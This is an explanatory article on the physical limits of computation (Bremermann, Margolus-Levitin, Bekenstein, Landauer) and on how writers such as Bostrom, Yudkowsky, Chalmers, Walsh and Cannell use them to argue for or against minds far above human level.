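# Physical limits of computation in arguments about how far intelligence can exceed the human level

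## What are the physical limits, and how far below them is the human brain?

The laws of physics limit how fast a piece of matter can process information, how much information it can hold, and how little heat it can release when it erases information. Physicists worked out the main limits between 1961 and 1998, mostly with computers and black holes in mind. People now also use them to argue about superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every cognitive task. The limits allow a comparison between what a brain does and what the same matter or energy could do. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others take the size of that difference as evidence that far greater minds are possible, while other writers cite the limits as evidence that intelligence has a ceiling. Critics of both arguments say that operations per second are a poor guide to what a mind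 can do.

All of them need the numbers first, and the numbers depend heavily on which limit one picks.

### Speed: Bremermann, Margolus and Levitin

In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed that no processor of mass m can handle more than mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. This is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (Gorelik, 2009) traces the formula to two assumptions. The first, from quantum theory, is that an operation lasting a time Δt requires an energy of at least about h/Δt. The second, from relativity, is that a processor of mass m has at most mc² of energy. Bremermann used the result to argue that some problems are too big for any computer.

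Physicists have since criticized the derivation. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), reports the complaint that Bremermann misread the quantum relation between energy and time, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) describes the validity of his treatment as "largely disputed". Gorelik objects that the formula leaves out the processor's size. A signal needs time to cross the machine, and shrinking the machine to reduce that time would eventually turn it into a black hole. This limits a processor that works one step at a time to about 10^43 steps per second, whatever its mass.

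A theorem that Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin published in 1998 has a firmer basis. It sets a minimum time for a quantum system to move between orthogonal states, which are states that a measurement can always tell apart. A bit flipping from 0 to 1 is one such move. If the system's average energy above its lowest possible level is E, the move takes at least h/(4E), where h is Planck's constant.

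Y. Jack Ng gives a short proof in *Spacetime foam* (2008). The state is a superposition of energy levels E_n, with weights p_n that add up to 1. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is a complex number whose real part is the sum of p_n cos(2πE_n t/h). For positive x, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), so the real part is at least 1 − 4Et/h plus a multiple of the imaginary part, where E is the average energy. When the two states are orthogonal, both parts of the overlap are zero, so 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, and therefore t ≥ h/4E.

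A system therefore makes at most 4E/h such moves per second. Lloyd substitutes mc² for E and gets 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second for one kilogram, four times Bremermann's figure. The machine's arrangement doesn't change the total rate, because splitting the energy among more logic gates slows each gate in proportion. However, Michael Frank finds in *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* that a machine running through a long sequence of distinct states needs twice the time per step, which would halve the rate.

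A more serious doubt is whether each operation needs its own move to an orthogonal state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum system in which it does not. For a calculation of G steps, he spread the system's internal clock over about G positions, as a broad wave. As the wave moves forward, the system performs all G steps while passing through only about three orthogonal states, however large G is, and the ratio of computing speed to energy grows without limit. Jordan still thinks it unlikely that physics allows unlimited speed, but he concludes that energy alone does not set the limit, and that deriving one also requires assumptions about how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals travel. He leaves open whether noise would ruin such a machine, and whether its speed could keep growing without ever stronger interactions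 between its parts. Lloyd's number therefore limits how fast matter can change state, but it limits computing speed only if further assumptions hold.

### Memory: the Bekenstein bound and the ultimate laptop

The usual limit on memory is one the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. A system that fits inside a sphere of radius R and has total energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h/2π. He derived this from a thought experiment in which an object falls into a black hole. The object's entropy (in effect, the number of bits needed to specify its exact state) disappears from view, while the hole's own entropy grows with its surface area. If the object could hold more than the bound allows, total entropy would fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics. Bekenstein's *How does the entropy/information bound work?* restricts the bound to complete, isolated systems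 with weak gravity, and requires E to include the mass of every part. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere (radius 6.2 centimetres), the formula gives 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

Lloyd's own estimate for an object of this size is far lower. He imagines an "ultimate laptop", a computer of one kilogram and one litre that runs at the limits of physics. All of its mass serves as usable energy, so the litre contains radiation at 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin instead of ordinary matter. Lloyd compares its appearance to a thermonuclear explosion. Counting the states available to that radiation gives about 2 × 10^31 bits, each of which could flip about 10^19 times per second.

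The two figures differ by a factor of about 10^11. *The Bekenstein Bound* (Page, 2018) gives a formula that accounts for the difference. The share of the bound that hot radiation can reach shrinks as the object gets larger and more energetic, and for a kilogram in a litre it is about 10^-11. A black hole does reach the bound, but a one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of about 10^-27 metres and would hold, by Lloyd's calculation, only 4 × 10^16 bits. No known arrangement of a kilogram in a litre reaches the 10^42 bits that the bound allows for a laptop-sized object.

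Physicists argue about this bound too. Page has proposed counterexamples, including a long coaxial cable coiled inside a small sphere, where the electromagnetic field has more low-energy states than the bound permits. Bekenstein replies that the metal of the cable has mass, and that counting it restores the bound. Page accepts that such counterexamples fail for complete systems, but objects that nobody can then define R, since quantum fields extend through all of space. Horacio Casini later proved one version of the bound by redefining its terms. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) still call the idea that the bound is a general limit on information "folklore rather than established fact". In their model of a communication channel, ordinary bits and quantum bits obey the bound, but a more exotic resource, the zero-bit, need not.

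Little of this applies to the laptop, which has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. In the case Page works out numerically, the violation appears only when 2πRE/ħc is below about 0.0001, and for the laptop that quantity is around 10^42.

### Heat: the Landauer limit

The limits so far concern the energy a machine contains. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a limit on the energy it uses up. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014), a review in *Nature*, gives the room-temperature value as 2.85 × 10^-21 joules. Erasure releases heat because the basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one. When a computer resets a bit to 0 regardless of its earlier value, the record of that value must end up elsewhere,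 in the random motion of molecules.

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, because the input can be recovered from the output. An AND gate does lose information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done with reversible steps alone. For instance, one can replace AND with a gate that leaves both inputs unchanged and flips a third bit only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it then holds the answer. Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit, but the machine needs memory to store everything it does not erase.

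Dissipating less than the Landauer limit is hard in practice. Markov describes superconducting circuits that do so when cooled to 4 kelvin, but they apparently fail to scale to large sizes. Errors are another problem, because a machine that corrects them has to get rid of the faulty bits. Lloyd calculates that even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, the ultimate laptop would need a power supply of 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. He takes this as a reason to run it well below its maximum speed.

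### The brain's computing power

The brain's speed has to be estimated. The most useful estimate here comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

Carlsmith's main method starts from the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Allowing 1 FLOP per signal for a simple model, and up to 100 for a model that covers learning and other complications, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks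 as well as the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is necessary.

These figures describe an amount of computation that would probably suffice, not a measurement of what the brain does or the minimum needed. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, found no consensus, and asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. Scaling up one detailed model of how a single neuron responds to its inputs to the whole brain would take about 10^21 FLOP per second, a million times his central figure. Biologists have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions.

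### The size of the gap

Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second is about 5 × 10^35 times the brain estimate of 10^15, a gap of about 35 orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's range moves this by two orders in either direction, and adjusting for the brain's actual mass of about 1.5 kilograms hardly changes it. However, Lloyd's limit is for matter that has become a fireball. Lloyd also considers a kilogram of matter that stays matter, with one bit stored on each of its roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei and flipped by ordinary electromagnetic forces. It could perform about 10^40 operations per second, which reduces the gap to about 25 orders of magnitude.

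The Landauer limit gives a much smaller gap. The brain runs on about 20 watts at 310 kelvin. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second, about 7 orders of magnitude above 10^15.

| Limit | Maximum per second | What it counts | Multiple of 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margolus-Levitin, 1 kg, all mass as energy | 5.4 × 10^50 | changes of state | 5 × 10^35 |
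| Bremermann, 1 kg | 1.4 × 10^50 | bits processed | 1 × 10^35 |
| Lloyd's estimate for 1 kg of ordinary matter | 10^40 | operations on bits | 10^25 |
| Landauer, 20 watts at 310 kelvin | 7 × 10^21 | bit erasures | 7 × 10^6 |
| Landauer, at 8 erasures per FLOP | 9 × 10^20 | 8-bit FLOP | 9 × 10^5 |
| Landauer, at 512 erasures per multiplication | 10^19 | 8-bit multiplications | 10^4 |

As the third column shows, none of the first four rows measures what Carlsmith counts, so the comparison calls for caution. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits unless the machine saves an input. According to one analysis that Carlsmith cites, the most efficient current digital design for multiplication erases 512 bits. At that rate, the gap of seven orders of magnitude shrinks to four. The same kind of correction makes little difference to the larger gap. A digital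 chip uses about 3,000 transistors to multiply two 8-bit numbers, and even if each transistor required a full change of state, Lloyd's figure would still exceed the brain's by 32 orders of magnitude.

A reversible computer that erased almost no information could do far more than 7 × 10^21 operations per second on 20 watts. In principle the brain could work like this, in which case the Landauer limit would put no cap on the FLOP needed to imitate it. Most of the experts who discussed this with Carlsmith doubted that the brain works this way. It is warm, its parts are large, and it relies on diffusion to carry signals, all of which waste energy. A single spike in the cortex dissipates at least ten billion times kT.

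Engineers raise a different objection, that the largest of these limits have no bearing on any machine anyone might build. Markov calls limits derived from energy "very loose" and Lloyd's results too loose to obstruct practical computers. Carlsmith also sets Lloyd's figure aside as too high to be informative. Markov finds a tighter constraint in communication, drawing on a 1988 paper by David Fisher. In t steps, a signal can reach only those processors within a distance proportional to t. Their number grows as t³, so together they can complete a number of operations proportional to t⁴. A calculation that takes T steps on a single processor therefore needs at least on the order of T^(1/4) steps on any parallel machine in three-dimensional space, however many processors it has. Communication delay is an extreme problem for the ultimate laptop, in which each bit could flip about ten billion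 times while light crosses the machine.

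## How are the limits used to argue that minds could far exceed ours?

The headroom argument starts from the distance between brains and physical limits and concludes that minds far above the human level are possible. As a list of premises, it looks like this:

1. Physics permits far more computation than human brains perform.
2. Machines can approach what physics permits.
3. More computation gives more intelligence.
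4. Therefore, minds far more intelligent than humans are possible.

Few authors state all of this. Most support the first two premises with numbers and leave the reader to supply premise 3. Premise 2 doesn't require a machine to come close to a limit. If the limit is ten million times the brain's capacity, a machine that falls a thousand times short of it still has ten thousand times the brain's capacity.

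Premise 3 is harder to defend, partly because it is ambiguous. Someone with plenty of spare computing power could run a human-like mind faster, run many copies of it, or build a mind that understands things no human can. Physical limits bear fairly directly on how fast minds could run and how many there could be, but a further argument is needed to show that a mind could understand more than humans can.

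### Freitas and Kurzweil

Robert Freitas made an early version of the comparison in "Xenopsychology", a 1984 magazine article about alien minds. He proposed a "sentience quotient", the base-10 logarithm of a brain's processing rate in bits per second divided by its mass in kilograms. A human neuron handles roughly 1,000 bits per second and has a mass of about 10^-10 kilograms, which gives humans a score of +13. The scale ends near +50, at Bremermann's limit, about 37 orders of magnitude above humans.

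The quotient is a poor measure of intelligence even among animals. Because it divides by mass, an insect with neurons like ours scores about the same as a human. It measures how good a material is at computing, so the 37 orders of magnitude are room for improvement only in that respect.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used Lloyd's ultimate laptop in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He assumes that 10^16 calculations per second would match one human brain, and he counts ten billion brains as a human civilization. On those assumptions, the laptop would equal about five trillion trillion civilizations. Kurzweil measures intelligence in human brains, so his figure describes an enormous number of human-level thinkers, which may or may not add up to one far greater mind.

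### Bostrom on hardware and stars

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares brains and computers part by part in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage from chapter 3, available as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he says that neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles per second, seven orders of magnitude faster. At the neurons' rate, the brain can perform at most about a hundred sequential steps per second, so it has to work in parallel, and many important algorithms are hard to parallelize.

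Signals in the brain are also slow, travelling along axons, the output fibres of neurons, at 120 metres per second or less, while optical links between processors work at the speed of light. Signal speed limits how large a brain can be. If any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain can occupy at most about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet.

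Bostrom adds that computer hardware can keep growing "up to very high physical limits", which he says are vastly higher than those of biological tissue. These claims cover premises 1 and 2, although the main text gives no figure for the limits.

Bostrom also comes closer than most to stating premise 3. He argues that minor differences in brain volume and wiring between humans and other apes had major consequences, and that machines will allow much greater changes in "computing resources and architecture", with consequences that are probably even more profound. The mention of architecture is important because physical limits only concern amounts. By his own figures, a human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's but only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's, so the amount of brain can't be what sets humans apart from whales. Several other advantages on his list, such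 as the ease of editing and copying software, don't depend on physical limits either.

The best-known calculation in the book is in Box 7, where Bostrom estimates how much computing a technologically mature civilization could do with all the stars it could reach. It goes as follows:

- Probes travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10^20 stars before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of range. At half the speed of light, the number is about 6 × 10^18.
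- Around each star, the civilization builds a Dyson sphere, a system of collectors that captures most of the star's output. For a star like the Sun this is about 4 × 10^26 watts.
- Computers working close to the Landauer limit turn this power into about 10^47 operations per second. Dividing the Sun's output by the room-temperature limit gives the same figure.
- With about 10^20 stars, the total is 10^67 operations per second. A typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds, so the civilization gets 10^85 operations altogether.
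- Simulating one human brain takes perhaps 10^18 operations per second, or about 10^27 for a life of a hundred years. Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives.

Bostrom regards this as a lower bound, because reversible computing, colder computers or additional energy sources could raise it. He repeated the 10^58 figure in a 2020 paper with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, as Pablo (2022) notes in an encyclopedia entry on humanity's "cosmic endowment". Other estimates are lower. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives about 10^42 operations per second for each star, a hundred thousand times fewer than Bostrom's estimate, and also converts them into human-equivalent lives.

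These calculations count minds, and each of the 10^58 lives is a human life with ordinary abilities. The operations also take place around stars in different galaxies, millions of light-years apart, so no single mind could use them all for one train of thought. In Box 7, Bostrom wants to show how much is at stake in the future, and a count of lives is appropriate for that. The count is weaker evidence of how clever one mind could be, since it shows at most that computing power would not be scarce.

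Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* cites an estimate of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet, and estimates of 10^14 to 10^17 for a human mind. By these estimates, such a computer could run at least 10^25 human minds at once.

### Yudkowsky on wasted energy and slow neurons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) argues that people overestimate how much humans differ in intelligence. He describes the whole range from "village idiot to Einstein" as a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. That comparison only covers intelligence up to the human level, so he uses physics to argue that there is also room above it.

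Yudkowsky argues that a brain could physically run a million times faster without being smaller or colder and without reversible computing. By his figures, the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times per second, and the fastest axons carry signals at 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. He puts the energy used by each operation at a synapse at about 1.5 × 10^-14 joules, more than a million times the Landauer limit at room temperature.

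The conclusion depends on the figures for both signals and energy. In a brain sped up a million times, signals would have to travel at about half the speed of light, which is extreme but physically allowed. If each operation used as much energy as it does now, the brain would also consume 20 megawatts instead of 20 watts. If each operation used no more energy than the Landauer limit, the brain could stay within 20 watts.

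A mind running a million times as fast as a human brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. But Yudkowsky's chapter also quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't equate speed with intelligence, and the physics in the chapter supports only a claim about speed.

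In a late 2021 passage quoted in Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated that the brain uses roughly 500,000 times more energy to compute than thermodynamics requires at body temperature. He attributed this to neurons having to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of their fibres before they can fire again. He contrasted the brain with ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the cell's fuel and may be close to 100 percent efficient. The enzyme is over 1.5 billion years old, he argued, and evolution has had much less time to improve large brains.

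Neuroscientists have reported gaps at least this large. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) put a neuron's apparent energy use per bit at 10^7 times the Landauer limit, or more than 10^9 times counting inhibition, the signals that keep neurons from firing. But they call the gap "ostensible" because other evidence suggests that the brain uses energy very economically. Cannell rejects Yudkowsky's figure, partly because he thinks a synapse does much more than switch a single bit.

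If the figure is right, a machine could do the brain's kind of work on far less energy, or far more of it on the same energy. In the passage, Yudkowsky states a similarly modest conclusion, that it is possible in principle to build a general AI that is much more computationally efficient than a human brain.

### The 10,000-fold speed claim

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a simpler argument from speed. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even unusually fast neurons fire only about a hundred times. A transistor that switches a billion times per second therefore switches ten million times for each spike of such a neuron. If the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, the transistor could do the work of 10,000 spikes in the time the neuron takes for one. At that speed, a year of human thought would take about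 53 minutes.

The book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, states outright that brains are not near the limits of physical possibility (premise 1) and that machines could get near them (premise 2). It adds that the speed advantage comes before any improvement in the quality of an AI's thinking.

The claim drew two main objections online. One is that 1,000 operations may be far too few, since a neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses, and imitating it could take millions or even billions of transistor operations. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that their 1,000 counts only steps that must happen one after another. Hundreds of transistors could work in parallel at each step, and adding more would make the machine larger but not slower. They acknowledge that the figure leaves out the computation that decides whether a neuron fires. There is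 no consensus on how much computation this takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand sequential steps.

The other objection is that moving data limits how fast a single mind can run. Today's AI chips spend much of their time fetching stored numbers from memory, and one chip has too little memory for a network as large as the brain. One critic estimates that such a network would need about a thousand chips with very fast connections between them. These chips could run a thousand copies of the mind at roughly human speed, but not one copy a thousand times faster.

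Defenders of the book answer that the passage is about what transistors can do, and that engineers could arrange them differently. This answer works if the claim is only about what is physically possible, but it doesn't support the suggestion that existing machines would already give a human-like mind a 10,000-fold speedup, because those machines have to move data as well as switch transistors.

### Which limits carry the argument

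Bostrom and Yudkowsky rely on the Landauer limit, the speed of neurons and the speed of light. Their arguments depend little on the much larger figures from Bremermann, Bekenstein and Lloyd. Bostrom mentions Lloyd's bound in the simulation paper but chooses more conservative estimates. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) cites the Bekenstein bound to explain why computers can't keep improving exponentially forever, since the bound limits how much information a volume can hold and a civilization expanding through space gains volume only in proportion to the cube of time.

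This makes the gap in their version of the headroom argument smaller but easier to defend. The argument doesn't require a computer made of matter at hundreds of millions of degrees, and it doesn't depend on Bremermann's derivation or the exact form of the Bekenstein bound, both of which are disputed. But how one counts the brain's operations matters much more for a gap of six or seven orders of magnitude than for a gap of 35.

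### Chalmers's cautious version

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers examines I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine more intelligent than humans could design a still more intelligent one, and so on. This process could fail if humans are already close to the highest possible intelligence. Chalmers accepts that physics and the principles of computation may set some maximum, but he sees little reason to think humans are near it. He writes that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper bound.

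The point about evolution doesn't depend on figures from physics. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a short popular essay, makes a similar point, describing the human level as an accident of constraints such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. The essay then calls that level a minor stop on the way to "the highest level of intelligence allowed by physics". This phrase assumes premise 3, because the limits physicists have derived apply to energy, information and speed, and none of them specifies a level of intelligence.

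Chalmers treats intelligence and speed as separate, so a mind that is only sped up doesn't count as more intelligent. He also thinks that software, more than hardware, is the main obstacle to human-level AI. His argument depends mainly on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Physical limits far above the human level only ensure that there is room for these increases to continue.

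Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural threat to the proportionality thesis. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence allowed a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent. The process would stall just above the human level even if physics allowed minds a trillion times more capable. He still finds the thesis plausible, because small differences between human designers can lead to very large differences in what they design.

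Yudkowsky (2013), one of the headroom argument's best-known advocates, also treats premise 3, which concerns the returns from adding resources, as an open question. He writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that nobody has a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI's problem-solving by adding resources or better algorithms.

### From computation to "therefore intelligence"

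One informal version of the argument, in an online post, calculates the maximum computing power of the Solar System. The calculation assumes a Dyson sphere that captures the Sun's entire output of 3.83 × 10^26 watts and powers a computer at 2.73 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes at least 2.61 × 10^-23 joules, so the computer could erase at most 1.47 × 10^49 bits per second.

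For comparison, the author estimates that all of humanity performs about 10^27 synapse updates per second (2.5 × 10^14 synapses per brain × 500 updates per second × 8.07 billion people). The computer exceeds this by a factor of about 10^22. The author concludes that the limit of computation, "and therefore intelligence", is far above all humans combined.

Some of the assumptions favor humans. Carlsmith estimates that each synapse receives at most about one signal per second, which would widen the gap to nearly 10^25. After comments from readers, the author also accepted that a computer could get around the Landauer limit, for instance by computing reversibly, which makes the result a lower bound.

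The low temperature causes more trouble, because a computer exactly as cold as its surroundings can't get rid of any heat. One reader calculated that to shed the Sun's full output at 4 kelvin, the sphere would need a radius of about 15 percent of a light-year. It could host a vast number of separate minds, but a signal would take more than three months to cross a single mind spread across the whole sphere.

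The inference marked by "therefore" also has a logical gap. In a mailing-list post, *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*, Resch (2023) argues that Lloyd's limits on speed and memory imply a physical limit on intelligence, because intelligence is limited by computation and memory and is to some extent a function of them. Being limited by computation and being a function of it are different claims. If intelligence requires computation, a limit on computation can limit intelligence. The headroom argument needs the stronger claim that extra computation, at least with the right software, is enough to produce extra intelligence. Otherwise, a high limit on computation would not show that high intelligence is possible.

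A more recent version of the argument explicitly includes software. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, by the research organisation Forethought, measures the distance from today's AI to the limits in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better software. Forethought estimates that better software could add about 13 orders of magnitude. Better chip technology could add about 2 orders of magnitude within the current approach and about 6 if it approached the Landauer limit, and reversible computing could perhaps add more. Forethought argues that if the limits are this high, AI could eventually have extreme capabilities.

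Of the 19 orders of magnitude from software and chip technology, 13 come from an estimate of how much algorithms can improve, which is not derived from any law of physics. Measuring progress in effective compute also means counting software improvements as additional hardware, and so assuming that the two are interchangeable.

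## Do physical limits put a ceiling on intelligence?

People also cite these limits to argue that intelligence can't far exceed the human level. According to this ceiling argument, thinking requires computation and physics limits computation, so intelligence can't increase forever. This is hard to dispute, and anyone who accepts the headroom argument can accept it too. But it rules out minds that greatly outperform the best humans only if the ceiling is low, and most of the disagreement is about whether it is.

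### Bremermann and Ashby on brute force

Bremermann used his limit more narrowly in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), to ask what a computer could achieve by trying every possibility. He rounded the limit up to 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram. The Earth has a mass of just under 6 × 10^27 grams and, by his figures, is at most 10^10 years old, or about 3 × 10^17 seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 4 × 10^92. A computer as heavy as the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could therefore process no more than about 10^93 bits.

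Many searches need far more than the 10^93 bits available to the Earth-sized computer. Bremermann cites an estimate of 10^120 possible move sequences in chess, so even at one bit per sequence the computer would fall short by a factor of 10^27. A 100-by-100 grid of black or white cells can show about 10^3000 patterns. Searching every combination of yes-or-no choices exceeds the limit at 309 choices, and doubling the size of the computer allows only one more choice. Bremermann concluded that "sheer speed" would not overcome the difficulties researchers were having with pattern recognition and theorem proving.

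Bremermann looked for ways to solve those problems without trying every possibility. The second half of his paper is about evolution, which can't have tried every combination of genes, since 10,000 genes with two variants each allow about 10^3000. He suspected that sexual reproduction helps by combining partial solutions from lineages that have stopped improving. Programs that imitated this came close to solving optimization problems with up to four variables, but stalled at eight. Computers later beat the best human chess players while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games. The limit rules out exhaustive search for large problems, but humans don't think by exhaustive search, and a superintelligence wouldn't have to either.

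W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, connected Bremermann's limit to the control of complex systems in 1964 and wrote a paper on its consequences in 1968. Problems beyond the limit became known as "transcomputable", which *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* defines as unsolvable with the matter and time available on our planet. In a 1966 journal note, which his online archive indexes under *Bremermann's limit*, Ashby concluded that nobody can study an arbitrary relation with a "cylindrance" above 270. Cylindrance is roughly the number of variables that one has to consider at once, and 270 two-valued variables have about 10^81 combinations. This applies only to arbitrary relations, and scientists routinely study systems with thousands of variables because real systems usually have patterns that let them consider a few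 variables at a time.

Ashby also argued more generally that neither machines nor people can be more intelligent than their power to receive and process information allows. *What is an intelligent machine?* (reposted in 2018) identifies intelligence with "appropriate selection", meaning picking the right option more often than chance would, which requires information. This implies a ceiling, but Ashby also wrote that we can make machines as intelligent as we please within it, and Bremermann put the limit on processing power at about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram.

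### Walsh and Yampolskiy

The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes the ceiling argument more directly in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). By "singularity" he means the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. Walsh expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that this growth would follow.

One of his six arguments concerns the "limits of intelligence". Physical limits such as the speed of light will constrain any thinking machine, although he grants that electronic machines probably have much higher limits than brains. He adds that complex systems can also have limits that don't appear in any law of physics, and that intelligence might have one. His example is Dunbar's number. Primates with larger brains live in larger groups, which suggests that humans can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable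 relationships.

Walsh concedes that nothing places humans at or near such a limit, but he sees equally little reason to think the limit is far above us. His example, Dunbar's number, gives him little support because it rises with brain size. It describes what a brain of a given size can do, so a similar limit on intelligence could be higher for a larger machine.

Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He agrees that limits exist, but thinks they may be so far out of reach that they make no practical difference to an intelligence explosion. In 2015, he had listed the results of Bremermann, Bekenstein and Lloyd as strict limits on self-improving software, and noted that some problems leave no room for improvement. Researchers have solved checkers, for example, so a program that plays it perfectly can't be improved on, however intelligent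 its successors are. In the 2017 paper, he also suggests that physical constants might change faster than machines improve, but he gives no reason to expect this.

Yampolskiy ends by calling the question open. Neither writer proposes a scale of intelligence that could be used to locate a ceiling, so the exchange couldn't have settled much. The known limits favor Yampolskiy on the amount of computation, because they are far above what the brain performs. Walsh's unknown limits could be anywhere, so they are weak evidence for a low ceiling.

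### Is the brain already near the limits?

Jacob Cannell gives the numbers that Walsh does not. He rejects Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain uses 500,000 times more energy than necessary, and argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and an earlier, longer post that the brain is already close to the practical limits on energy efficiency. If he is right, an AI that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room to improve its hardware further. His argument depends on three energy requirements that the simple Landauer formula leaves out. The pseudonymous critic DaemonicSigil disputes all three in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023).

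Heat makes bits flip at random, so a computer has to use more energy than the Landauer limit to store them reliably. At room temperature, the limit is about 0.018 electronvolts per bit (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). By Cannell's figures, a bit held by 0.02 electronvolts would be wrong almost half the time, and one held by 0.1 electronvolts about 1 percent of the time. He therefore uses a figure of about 1 electronvolt for a reliable bit, which is more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

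DaemonicSigil replies that a computer needs this energy to hold the bit but doesn't have to lose it. In principle, the computer can recover most of the energy when it erases the bit, and only the Landauer amount has to become heat. Cannell answers that conventional computers do lose all of this energy. He adds that the Landauer figure applies only to an erasure that takes almost unlimited time or fails half the time.

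A synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. Cannell treats it as an analogue device, which represents a number by a quantity of charged particles. Noise makes that quantity imprecise, so each extra bit of precision requires four times as many particles, and 8-bit precision requires about 65,000. At roughly 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication uses about 6,000 electronvolts.

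DaemonicSigil points out that no law of physics requires analogue arithmetic. The minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, the energy needed to erase 16 bits. Cannell objects that this ignores the circuitry and wiring of any workable multiplier. But even a current digital design that erases 512 bits would need only about 9 electronvolts at the Landauer limit, or about 500 at Cannell's figure of 1 electronvolt per bit, not counting the energy used by the wires.

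Cannell estimates that a wire dissipates 0.1 to 1 electronvolt for each nanometre a bit travels. He puts the brain's wiring at about a billion metres, carrying an average of 10 bits per second. Signalling would then take roughly 0.1 to 1 watt, one or two orders of magnitude less than the whole brain uses.

DaemonicSigil answers that moving a bit is different from erasing it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. On Earth, light and superconducting wires can carry signals with very little loss. Cannell considers optical parts too bulky for the short connections inside a chip, and superconductors impractical. One commenter cited an analysis of optical links that would use 6,000 electronvolts per bit from end to end. On Cannell's figures, such a link would use less energy than any wire longer than 6 to 60 micrometres. Cannell guessed that replacing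 wires longer than 100 micrometres might halve a chip's energy use.

In the discussion, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", and that a reversible computer could in principle be more efficient than the brain. He also denied ever having claimed that AI can't reach far beyond human ability. He was arguing against a scenario in which an AI slightly smarter than humans rapidly makes itself many orders of magnitude more efficient. As evidence, he notes that chip manufacturers are running out of ways to shrink circuits while brains are still more efficient, which he thinks would be surprising if brains were a million times worse than the limit. This is evidence about what engineers can build with known methods, and DaemonicSigil objects to presenting such engineering difficulties as if they were thermodynamic limits.

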